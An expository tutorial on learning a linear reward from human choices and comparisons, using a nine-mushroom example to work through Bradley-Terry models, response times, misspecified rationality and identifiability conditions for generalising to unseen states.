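# Learning a linear reward from human feedback, and whether it holds in unseen states

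## A linear reward over binary features

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the *learner*, estimates what a person wants from the person's choices, answers or words, and then acts on the estimate. The *reward* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person, and the learner cannot observe it directly. For example, a booking assistant that has watched a traveller choose ten flights must pick the eleventh from a new list. The ten choices help only if the assistant can infer something from them that also applies to flights that were not on the earlier lists.

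In one simple model where this can happen, each option has a few yes-or-no properties, and its reward is the sum of the values of the properties it has. The model simplifies human preferences, but it is popular because it makes few, explicit assumptions and readers can check its consequences by hand. Linear rewards are also used well beyond toy problems. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), a theoretical paper on training language models from human feedback, adopts the linear reward as a widely used assumption.

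### Nine mushrooms

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses a small world of this kind. A tourist is picking mushrooms, and a guide knows what each mushroom is worth. Every mushroom has one of three colours and one of three textures, which gives six *features*: green, red, blue, spotted, solid and striped. A feature is a yes-or-no property of an option, coded 1 if the option has it and 0 if not. Each feature has a *weight*, the amount it adds to the reward when present. The table shows the weights in its margins and each mushroom's reward in its cells.

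| | green (+2) | red (0) | blue (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **spotted (+1)** | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| **solid (0)** | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| **striped (−1)** | +1 | −1 | −3 |

An *action*, written a, is an option that the learner can choose, here one of the nine mushrooms. Its feature vector φ(a) is the list of its ones and zeros, and w is the list of weights in the same order. The *linear reward* is then

R(a) = w·φ(a),

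where the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. With the features in the order given above, w = (2, 0, −2, 1, 0, −1). A spotted red mushroom has φ(a) = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), so its reward is 0 + 1 = 1.

Green's value is arbitrary. Sumers and colleagues shuffled the features' values between participants, in case people notice colour more readily than texture. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) did the same in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, where language models replaced the human guides.

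A *state* is the set of actions available at one moment, here a patch of three different mushrooms the tourist can choose from. Nine mushrooms make 9 × 8 × 7 / 6 = 84 possible patches. A tourist who picks at random earns 0 on average, because each mushroom appears in equally many patches and the nine rewards sum to zero.

A tourist who knows the weights always takes the best of the three mushrooms in a patch. The best is the spotted green mushroom (+3) in 28 of the 84 patches, the solid green one (+2) in 21, a mushroom worth +1 in 25, and the solid red one (0) in 6. In the remaining 4 patches every mushroom is harmful, and the best is worth -1. The total is 147 points, or 1.75 per patch, and no learner can average more than that. A learner with badly mistaken weights can do worse than chance.

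### One choice per state

Repeated choices of this kind make up a *contextual linear bandit*. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. A gambler who pulls one lever doesn't learn what the others would have paid. "Contextual" means that the options change from round to round, and "linear" means that the reward is a linear function of the features. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (Jin, 2026) gives the standard version, in which the learner sees a set of feature vectors each round, picks one, and observes its reward plus random noise.

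The term "linear contextual bandit" is not used uniformly. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) uses it for the case where each action has its own unknown weight vector, and uses "stochastic linear bandit" for the case where all actions share one. The mushroom world has a single shared w. If each action had its own vector, what is learned about one mushroom would not apply to any other.

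In the mushroom world, a choice has no effect on which patch comes next. Sumers and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately, to study reward learning separately from planning. Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which an action also changes what the agent will face later, so a good agent has to plan. If such an agent fails, it may have the wrong reward or it may have planned badly, and it is hard to tell which from outside. The mushroom world is instead a bandit, which amounts to a one-step decision process. A tourist who knows w only has to work out which of three sums is the largest.

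This loses less than one might expect, because a planning problem can be rewritten as a linear bandit. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how. Each complete plan counts as one action, and its feature vector records the expected amount of each feature collected under that plan. The number of actions becomes enormous, but the number of weights stays the same, and the paper's guarantees depend only on that number.

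The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the reward lost by not choosing the best available action. If a patch holds a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3), taking the solid red one gives a regret of 1 and taking the striped blue one gives a regret of 4. In a patch where every mushroom is harmful, a tourist who takes the least harmful one has zero regret. Regret adds up over rounds, and a tourist who picks at random averages 1.75 per patch.

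Jin proved how slowly regret can grow when the learner does see noisy rewards, in the hard case where an adversary composes each menu after watching the learner's earlier choices. With d features, K options on a menu (no more than d) and a long enough run of T rounds, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as K^(1/4)·√(dT), up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. The bound does not depend on the total number of possible actions, which is much of the appeal of a linear reward.

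### Why the learner has to infer the weights

Jin's learner observes its reward, with noise, after every choice. A learner that acts for a person usually cannot, because the reward depends on what the person values. Trial and error is also unattractive where it is possible, especially when some mushrooms are poisonous. In a simulation by Sumers and colleagues, a learner that received no advice and learned the rewards by picking mushrooms accumulated 12.14 points of regret over its first 25 choices. That is far less than the roughly 44 points expected from random picking, but some of it came from picking poisonous mushrooms.

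Asking a person for w directly tends to fail. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) explains why, using driving as an example. A driver trades off the distance to the car in front, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and other things. Showing someone how to drive is much easier than writing down the weights for all of these. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed he could write down the weights with any confidence.

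Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of recovering a reward from behaviour that is optimal under it, and used a linear reward to handle large or infinite sets of states. They also found that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal, which is still a problem for the field. Abbeel and Ng partly avoided this problem by looking for behaviour that collects the same features as the expert's, in the same amounts. If the reward is linear, this behaviour earns as much as the expert's whatever the weights are, so their algorithm can succeed without finding the true weights. This is enough if the learner stays in the expert's environment, but less helpful if it has to act somewhere else.

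Amin and colleagues studied a bandit learner that faces many tasks under a person's supervision. The learner proposes an action in each new task, and the person steps in only when the proposal is clearly worse than the best action, and then shows the learner that best action. For d weights and a tolerance ε, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, no matter how many tasks it faces.

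In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021), a speaker who knows w sends one message to a listener who does not, and the actions are coloured shapes. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) replaces the shapes with mushrooms. In this version, the listener cannot observe rewards, and the speaker knows only the first of the patches that the listener will visit.

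A person can reveal information about w in several ways. A demonstration shows which action the person would take in a state. A comparison shows which of two actions the person prefers. A correction replaces the learner's action with a better one. A rating assigns a number to a single action. An instruction names an action to take ("pick the spotted red one"), and a description states the weight of a feature ("spots are worth +1"). A stated reason identifies the feature behind a choice.

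These signals can be treated in similar ways. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and descriptions as choices a person makes from a set of possible responses, so each response is evidence about the underlying reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) turns demonstrations, comparisons and corrections into inequalities, which require the weights to give the preferred option at least as large a sum as the rejected one. Comparisons are the usual signal in training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that nobody observes the quality of a response directly, so the reward has to come from annotators' judgements between pairs.

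### Beliefs about the weights

One signal seldom settles w, so it makes sense for the learner to keep track of every weight vector that is still possible, with a probability for each. The *prior* is this set of probabilities before a signal arrives, and the *posterior* is the set afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(w | signal) ∝ P(signal | w) × P(w).

A weight vector gains probability to the extent that it made the signal likely.

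Suppose each of the six mushroom weights can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible vectors. A learner with a uniform prior, as in the work of Sumers and colleagues, gives them all the same probability. Each weight averages 0, so every mushroom looks equally good. A guide who never errs then tells the learner that she prefers a spotted red mushroom to a solid red one. Red contributes the same amount to both, so her answer is informative only about texture. It leaves the 6,250 vectors in which spotted is worth more than solid. Among these, the weight of spotted averages +1 and that of solid −1, while the other four still average 0.

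With a linear reward, the expected reward of a mushroom is the sum of the average weights of its features. A learner that always picks the mushroom with the highest expected reward, breaking ties at random, now favors spotted mushrooms. Its average reward over the 84 patches rises from 0 to about 0.54. But the same answer also makes the learner rank striped (average 0) above solid (average −1), when solid is actually better. More signals would correct this, with each update starting from the posterior left by the previous one. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes an ideal flight-recommending assistant that updates in this way, using its belief after one round of choices as its prior for the next recommendation.

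### Three ways for a state to be new

An *unseen state* is a state for which the learner received no feedback. The term covers three cases, and a linear reward helps much more in some than in others.

The mildest case is a new set of known actions. The learner has had feedback on all nine mushrooms, but never on this particular patch of three. If it has the weights right, it can calculate each mushroom's reward and choose the highest. A list of nine rewards would work just as well here as six weights, so the reward doesn't need to be linear.

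The list gives no reward for a new combination of known features, but a linear reward does. Suppose a learner has never seen a spotted green mushroom, but has learned from solid and striped green ones that green is worth +2, and from spotted red ones that spots are worth +1. A linear reward correctly gives the spotted green mushroom +3. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) want a flight-booking assistant to generalize in the same way. It should learn a traveller's weights for features such as price and carrier, then book from new sets of flights without further instructions. As the number of features grows, the list quickly becomes much longer than the set of weights. Options that vary in ten respects, with three possibilities for each, have 59,049 combinations, but thirty weights are enough to calculate the reward for every combination.

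This depends on the assumption that a feature adds the same amount to the reward whatever other features are present. If spots were a good sign on green mushrooms and a sign of poison on red ones, no choice of six weights could express that. Adding a seventh feature, "red and spotted", with its own weight would make the reward linear again. But a learner that had never seen a spotted red mushroom would then face a new feature, rather than just a new combination of familiar ones.

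Linearity implies nothing about a new feature. If a purple mushroom turns up, w either has no entry for purple or has one that no feedback has affected. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer had grass and dirt paths in mind when she wrote its reward. When the robot encounters lava, its reward for crossing is whatever the formula happens to produce, and a robot that treats the formula as correct drives into the lava.

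"Inverse Reward Design" treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the places she had in mind. None of those places contained lava, so a reward that punishes lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it, and the posterior for the lava weight stays as wide as the prior. A robot that is also cautious about wide posteriors goes around the lava, but the same caution would make it walk past a purple mushroom worth +2.

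To do better, the learner needs information about the new feature itself. Language can provide this before the feature appears. Sumers and colleagues point out that a speaker can talk about features that are not physically present, for example by warning a tourist about a poisonous mushroom the tourist has not yet seen.

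## Choices and comparisons as evidence about the weights

To apply Bayes' rule, the learner needs a value for P(signal | w), so it needs a model of how a person with weights w produces the signal, including mistakes. Simply ruling out every weight vector that disagrees with an answer works only if the person never errs, because a single mistake would permanently rule out the true vector.

The most common model is *softmax* choice ("Boltzmann-rational choice" is another name for it). A person facing a set of actions picks action a with probability

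P(a | w) = exp(β w·φ(a)) / Σ_b exp(β w·φ(b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions in the set, a included. The number β measures how reliably she picks good actions. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best action almost every time. Suppose a patch holds a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). With β = 1 the guide picks them with probabilities 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. With β = 3 she picks the spotted red one 95% of the time. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which is much of the rule's appeal.

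Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a formal argument for modeling a person's choices with softmax. Suppose we know only that her choices fall short of the best possible reward by a certain amount on average. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, softmax has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest further assumptions.

With two actions and β = 1, the rule simplifies to the *Bradley-Terry* formula:

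P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(φ(a) − φ(b)))).

The *gap* is the reward of a minus the reward of b, w·(φ(a) − φ(b)). Features that both actions share cancel out.

This is logistic regression without an intercept. The inputs are the differences between the two feature vectors (each 1, 0 or −1), the outcome is whether the person picked a, and the coefficients are the weights. The learner fits the model by finding the w that makes the recorded answers most probable, which standard statistics packages can do. Each answer moves w along the feature difference by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is that answer's probability under the current w. A surprising answer therefore changes the weights much more than an expected one. If a feature never differs within a pair, the answers provide no evidence about its weight.

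### Other signals as choices

Jeon and colleagues extend the same rule to signals that don't look like choices. Their *reward-rational choice* has two ingredients. One is the set of options the person could have chosen from. The other is a *grounding function*, which translates each option into the learner's behaviour, since a reward attaches to behaviour and not to a shout or a sentence. The person then picks an option by softmax on the reward of the behaviour it stands for. In the mushroom world, four signals would look like this:

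| Signal | What the guide could have done | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| comparison | name either mushroom | that mushroom |
| demonstration | pick any mushroom in the patch | that mushroom |
| shouting "stop" | shout, or stay silent | picking nothing, or the mushroom the tourist is reaching for |
| "pick a green one" | give any instruction | a random mushroom that fits the instruction |

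Suppose the tourist reaches for a solid blue mushroom, which is worth −2. Picking nothing is worth 0, so with β = 1 the guide shouts with probability 1/(1 + e^−2) = 0.88. The tourist can infer from a shout that the mushroom is probably bad. The guide's silence is also evidence, because she could have shouted. Jeon and colleagues find the same structure in a designer's choice of a written reward and in a pair of shoes lined up by the door, since somebody made the effort to line them up.

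The choice set is a weak point in learning from demonstrations, because the learner has to guess which options the person had. In a comparison, it knows both. If the guide takes a solid red mushroom because a tree hides the spotted green one, a learner that can see both will draw the wrong conclusion about green. The formalism also assumes the guide chooses well for the present patch, so a guide who is trying to teach needs a different model.

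### One answer gives the direction but hardly the size

When the guide compares the solid green mushroom with the solid blue one, the weight of "solid" cancels. The difference in reward is the weight of green minus the weight of blue, and its true value is 2 − (−2) = 4. The guide therefore picks green with probability 1/(1 + e^−4) = 0.982.

The learner doesn't know the gap. Under the uniform prior on whole-number weights from −2 to 2, the gap lies between −4 and 4, and middling values are more likely because more pairs of weights produce them. When the guide picks green, the probabilities change as follows:

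| Gap | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| P(picks green) | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.982 |
| Posterior | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.086 | 0.200 | 0.234 | 0.211 | 0.152 | 0.079 |

The probability that green beats blue rises from 0.40 to 0.68, and the probability that blue beats green falls from 0.40 to 0.12. The average weight of green moves from 0 to 0.63 and that of blue to −0.63. (The same answer from a guide who never errs would have moved them to +1 and −1.)

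The answer gives the learner much less information about the size of the gap. A gap of 4 was half as likely as a gap of 3 before the answer, and is 0.52 times as likely afterwards. If the weights could go beyond 2, a gap of 5 would predict the answer with probability 0.993, against 0.982 for a gap of 4. The guide would have to pick green 61 times in a row to double the odds of 5 against 4. By contrast, a gap of 0 predicts the answer with probability 0.5, so five green answers in a row raise the odds of 4 against 0 almost thirtyfold. If the guide always picks green, a larger gap always fits her answers better, so the estimate from logistic regression without a prior grows without bound.

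Statisticians measure this with *Fisher information*, which indicates how precisely the data can estimate a number. For one answer it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking a. The information is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 16 answers if the two mushrooms are nearly tied and about 227 if the gap is 4.

Measurements on people show the same imbalance. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other. An answer carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was.

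### Response times

A learner that needs the sizes of the weights could ask people to choose between options they value almost equally. But it has to know the weights roughly before it can find these near-ties, and people take longer to answer them. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) proposes using the response time as evidence too, since it takes no extra effort to record.

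The proposal rests on the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology. While a person looks at two options, a running total of evidence starts at zero. It drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the gap u, and random noise jolts it up and down along the way. If the total reaches +h she picks a, and if it reaches −h she picks b. A cautious person has a higher barrier h, so she answers more slowly and more consistently. Under this model,

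P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2hu)), and average decision time = (h/u) × tanh(hu),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. (At u = 0 the average time is h².) The choice probability is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with β = 2h.

With h = 0.5, the probabilities match those of the mushroom example. The average decision time is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.121 at a gap of 4 and 0.099 at a gap of 5. When the gap grows from 4 to 5, the choice probability changes by about one percentage point, while the average decision time falls by 18%.

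The learner codes each answer as +1 for a and −1 for b, so the average answer is tanh(hu). Dividing this by the average time cancels the tanh term and leaves u/h. The learner computes this ratio for every pair it has asked about and runs an ordinary linear regression of the ratios on the feature differences. The result is w/h, which ranks all actions as w does. In the mushroom example, the paper's variance formulas imply that answers and times together give at least 6.8 times as much information as answers alone at a gap of 4. The theory does not guarantee a gain for near-ties, and in the paper's simulations the times added little there but did no harm.

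The paper then tested the estimator on three datasets about food: 42 people choosing between gambles over two snacks, 31 people accepting or rejecting snacks against a fixed reference, and 39 people choosing between pairs of snacks. For each person, it fitted a diffusion model, generated artificial answers and response times from that model, and ran several learners to find the person's favourite option within a fixed total time. The learner that used response times picked the wrong favourite less often than the choice-only learners on all three datasets. The paper reports the spread of error rates across participants but gives no single figure for the improvement. Because the answers came from fitted diffusion models, the test can't show how well the method works for people who don't follow the model.

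Some later work uses the recorded response times directly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. It found that response times retain information about preferences that choices discard, even though the diffusion model is only an approximation. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) also reports useful predictive accuracy from response times in an experiment on the same kind of choice. In the tilted-bar data, average response time fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A response time gave only 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, but this was hundreds of times more than the answer gave. The method also depends on people paying attention, because a crowd worker who checks her phone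 during a comparison will seem to have found it difficult.

### When the noise level is wrong

A learner that sees only choices can't separate β from the size of the weights, because the softmax rule contains only their product. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes this point using a temperature τ = 1/β, since multiplying all the weights and τ by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every reward difference. If people label a pair correctly 90% of the time, either change lowers that rate to 75%.

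Assuming the wrong β is harmless in the simplest case. If the guide's β is 0.5 and the learner assumes 1, then with enough answers it will estimate every weight at half its true value, giving green +1 and spotted +0.5. The mushrooms keep their order, so the learner still picks the best one in any patch. The scale matters when the learner has few answers, or when it combines signals with different noise levels.

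Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied both situations in small grid worlds whose rewards were linear in the cells' colours. They found that overestimating β is much worse than underestimating it. They attribute this to a high β making the learner overconfident. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true weights shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

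In the mushroom example, suppose the guide slips once and picks solid blue over solid green. If the learner assumes β = 1, she must give five correct answers to offset the evidence her slip gave for a gap of 0 over the true gap of 4. If the learner assumes β = 3, she must give seventeen. Assuming too low a β does less harm, since the learner only stays unsure for longer. If the person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes.

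Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β separately for each kind of feedback. In their study of seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations hard to give, while comparisons stayed easy. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample was very small, but simulations supported the same conclusion. To fit β, the researchers told people which reward to pursue and observed how well they pursued it. This is easy in a grid world but harder when the reward is a person's own preferences among flights.

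### Whether people choose this way

The softmax rule also contains an assumption about what people compare. For behaviour that takes several steps, researchers usually assume that people compare the sums of the rewards collected. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead compare regret, summed over the steps. For example, two clips might each show a delivery van using two dollars of fuel, with the van driving towards its destination in the first and away from it in the second. The sums of the rewards are equal, but most people would prefer the first clip.

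Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with rewards in dollars and collected 1,812 preferences between pairs of clips from 50 of them. They scored each model by its average log loss on answers it had not seen, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. The summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they typically gave the answer a person chose a probability of about 0.54 and 0.57 respectively, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The regret model describes the preferences better, though neither model predicts individual answers well. With 180 or more preferences, both models led to near-optimal driving, and with fewer, the regret model did so more reliably.

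The reward and regret models usually agree on one-step choices. When both mushrooms come from the same patch, the reward of the best mushroom there appears in both regrets and cancels, leaving only the difference in reward between the two picks. The models can disagree when the mushrooms come from different patches. Suppose one tourist took a spotted red mushroom (+1) where nothing better was growing, and another took a solid green one (+2) and left a spotted green one (+3) behind. The guide prefers the second tourist's pick with probability 0.73 if she judges by reward, and the first tourist's pick with the same probability if she judges by regret. No single set of six weights can account for judgements based on regret, because they depend on what else was growing in the patch. The models can also disagree when outcomes involve luck, as with a lottery ticket that happens to win, or when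 a step affects what comes later.

Annotators who compare two responses to the same prompt are close to the same-patch case. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that most training of language models on human feedback treats each response as a single step, which removes the difference between the regret and summed-reward models of preference. They also found that training people to judge by one of these models brought their answers close to it, while rewording the question had a smaller and less consistent effect. In a follow-up experiment, people had to apply their training to a new task, and the effect disappeared for one of the models, perhaps because they were tired.

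Uneven attention is a more serious problem for one-step choices. Xing assumes β differs from pair to pair, because some differences are easy to see and others take effort. An even split between two options can then mean they are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way few people notice. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a small reward gap in both cases.

Xing gives an example with three items worth 2, 1 and 0, like the solid green, spotted red and solid red mushrooms. Suppose people prefer solid green to each of the others 60% of the time, and spotted red to solid red 88% of the time, since spots are easy to see when the colour is the same. The majority prefers the better item in every pair. Yet if all three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives spotted red a score of about 1.11, solid green 0.98 and solid red 0. More answers of the same kind only make the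 learner more confident in the wrong order. Response times may help less here than one would hope, because in the diffusion model inattention would slow the drift just as a small difference in value does.

If one score per item explained all choices, the log-odds of the choices would add up to zero around any loop of items, such as green to red to blue and back to green. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes between pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two anonymous responses. The part of the votes that no set of scores can reproduce was 4.2%, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, about 0.003 bits per vote, and pooling many voters and prompts could also produce it. The evidence weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side.

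*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a similar failure with four responses in two groups. The raw preferences favor one group, but the fitted Bradley-Terry reward is higher on average for the other.

More general results are also discouraging, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone generally isn't enough to infer both a person's reward and how she chooses, because many combinations of the two explain the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward. A learner that assumes softmax correctly identifies the best actions only if the person takes them most often, and Xing's example shows that for comparisons even this condition isn't enough.

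Schwarzer and colleagues respond by dropping the model of how people choose. They collect behaviour from tasks where the reward is already known and train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour. The method doesn't require people to be rational, but it does require them to behave the same way when the reward is unknown.

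## When feedback on some states fixes the choice in new ones

Even with the right model of how people choose and unlimited answers, a learner may be unable to work out the best mushroom in a new patch, because the answers may contain no information about which one is best. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough of the available kind of feedback would determine it. Only the differences in reward between the mushrooms the learner will have to choose from need to be identifiable, not every weight.

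### Four contrasts among six weights

Every mushroom has exactly one colour and one texture. Suppose we add 5 to the weights of green, red and blue. Every mushroom is now worth 5 more, so the differences between mushrooms don't change. The guide answers every comparison as before, and the best mushroom in each patch stays the same. Adding 5 to the weights of the three textures has no effect on these either. We can therefore learn only four independent facts about the six weights from comparisons, for example green minus red, red minus blue, spotted minus solid, and solid minus striped. These differences are called *contrasts*.

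The learner doesn't need the two missing facts, because no choice between mushrooms depends on them. Amin and colleagues make the same point about planning. They call two rewards *behaviourally equivalent* if the same plans are optimal under both in every possible task, and prove that this is true only when the rewards differ by the same constant in every state. A learner can then choose the constant by convention. In the mushroom world, it could require the colour weights and the texture weights each to sum to zero, as the true weights do.

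This depends on the tourist's options. If the tourist may also pick nothing, which is worth 0, adding 5 to every colour makes picking seem better than it is. Comparisons between mushrooms can't show whether the best mushroom in a bad patch is worth picking, but a shout of "stop" can, because it compares picking a mushroom with picking nothing.

### When the learner knows the gaps

Let x = φ(a) − φ(b) be the feature difference for a pair the guide has compared. If the learner has the probability p that she picks a, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the reward gap exactly: w·x = ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the learner has the gaps for pairs with differences x₁, …, xₘ and is given a new pair with difference z.

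**Span condition.** The known gaps fix the new gap if and only if z = c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ for some numbers c₁, …, cₘ, positive or negative.

If z = c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ, then w·z = c₁(w·x₁) + … + cₘ(w·xₘ), and the learner knows every term on the right. Now suppose z can't be written this way. Then z has a part v that is perpendicular to all the observed differences, so v·xᵢ = 0 for each of them while v·z is not zero. Adding a multiple of v to w leaves every known gap unchanged but can give the new gap any value. Only outside knowledge, such as a limit on the size of the weights, could then constrain the new gap.

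Four well-chosen comparisons are enough for the whole mushroom world. Suppose the guide compares solid green with solid red, solid red with solid blue, spotted red with solid red, and solid red with striped red. The reward gaps are 2, 2, 1 and 1. Neither spotted green nor striped blue appears in these comparisons, but the difference between them is the sum of the four observed differences, so the gap must be 6. The same four answers determine the gap for all 36 pairs of mushrooms. As before, a wrong β changes the scale but not the order.

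### When the learner knows only the order

A guide who never errs gives the learner less information, because her answer shows that w·x is positive but not how large it is. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe each kind of feedback by the set of rewards it leaves possible. A known choice probability gives an equation that the reward must satisfy, whereas a preference alone gives only an inequality. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) likewise turns each stated comparison into a linear inequality on the unknown weights.

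**Cone condition.** Suppose some w satisfies w·xᵢ > 0 for every observed difference xᵢ. Then a new difference z satisfies w·z > 0 for every such w if and only if z = c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ, where no c is negative and at least one is positive.

The set of all such sums, together with zero, is called the *cone* of the observed differences. If z is such a sum, w·z is a sum of positive terms, so it is positive. If a nonzero z lies outside the cone, Farkas's lemma provides a vector v with v·xᵢ ≥ 0 for every observed difference and v·z < 0. If w fits the answers and w·z is positive, adding a large enough multiple of v to w gives a vector that still fits every answer but reverses the order of the new pair. Limiting the size of the weights doesn't prevent this, because shrinking them all by a common factor leaves every order unchanged.

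The difference matters even with only nine mushrooms. The order alone in the four comparisons above shows that green is better than red, red is better than blue, spotted is better than solid and solid is better than striped. The learner can therefore rank the 27 pairs in which one mushroom is at least as good in both colour and texture. It can't rank the other 9, where the mushroom with the better colour has the worse texture, such as striped green against spotted blue. The learner can be sure which mushroom is best in 53 of the 84 patches of three. If the guide adds that she prefers striped green to spotted blue, that number rises to 63.

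*Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that predicts a preference only when every set of weights that fits the data gives the same preference. In the paper's example, a person ranks four single attributes from worst to best as first, second, third and fourth. The weights 1, 2, 3 and 5 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 3, 4 and 5. Under the first set, an option with the first and fourth attributes beats an option with the second and third by 6 to 5, but under the second set it loses by 6 to 7. A learner that had picked either set would have confidently predicted a preference that the ranking doesn't support.

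To test whether A must beat B, their learner finds the weights that favour B most while still fitting the answers. This is a linear program, so it is quick to solve. If A still scores higher with those weights, A must be better. New answers can add predictions but never reverse one, as long as some weights still fit all the answers. Adding features for combinations of attributes, such as "red and spotted", can only remove predictions. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) also infers a preference when its opposite would contradict the data, but under the weaker assumption that a mixture of two options is never worse than the worse of the two. Linear preferences also meet this assumption, so a learner that can assume linearity settles at least as many comparisons.

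Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, explain why a guide who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. If the mistakes follow a known rule such as Bradley-Terry, the learner can infer the difference in reward between two options from how often the guide errs, and can use the span condition instead of the cone condition. Without mistakes, they show, the learner may be unable to recover the weights from any number of answers. For example, if more of each feature is always good and one option in every pair has more of everything, the learner can predict every answer in advance, so the answers reveal nothing about how to trade one feature against another.

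Such a learner still does well on new pairs of the same kind. Ge and colleagues prove that, without noise, it can predict new comparisons from the same source with an error of at most ε after a number of answers roughly proportional to d/ε, where d is the number of weights. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence about the weights.

### One comparison with two explanations

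Suppose the learner has seen the guide choose only between spotted green and striped blue, often enough to know that their rewards differ by 6. Colour and texture both contribute to this difference, but the learner can't tell from these choices how much each contributes. The true split is 4 for colour and 2 for texture.

A common way to choose among weights that fit equally well is to take those with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the same weights, because each answer moves w only along an observed difference. Here the smallest fit gives green and spotted +1.5 each and blue and striped −1.5 each, so it attributes 3 of the gap to color and 3 to pattern. The learned reward is then 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 for striped green and −1.5 + 1.5 = 0 for spotted blue, a tie, although their true rewards are 1 and −1.

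The new comparison fails the span condition. With the features in their usual order, the observed difference is (1, 0, −1, 1, 0, −1) and the new one is (1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1). These vectors are perpendicular, so the old comparison has no bearing on the new one. A Bayesian learner with the uniform prior from earlier also expects a tie, but it measures its uncertainty, giving probability 0.3 to a gap of +2, 0.4 to a gap of 0 and 0.3 to a gap of −2.

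A test on typical patches would barely reveal the mistake, because the learner with the 3 and 3 split averages 1.63 points per patch over all 84 patches, against a maximum of 1.75. This is partly luck, since its fit leaves red and solid at zero, which happens to be right. In a valley where only striped green and spotted blue grow, it would have to choose between them at random and would lose 1 point per choice on average.

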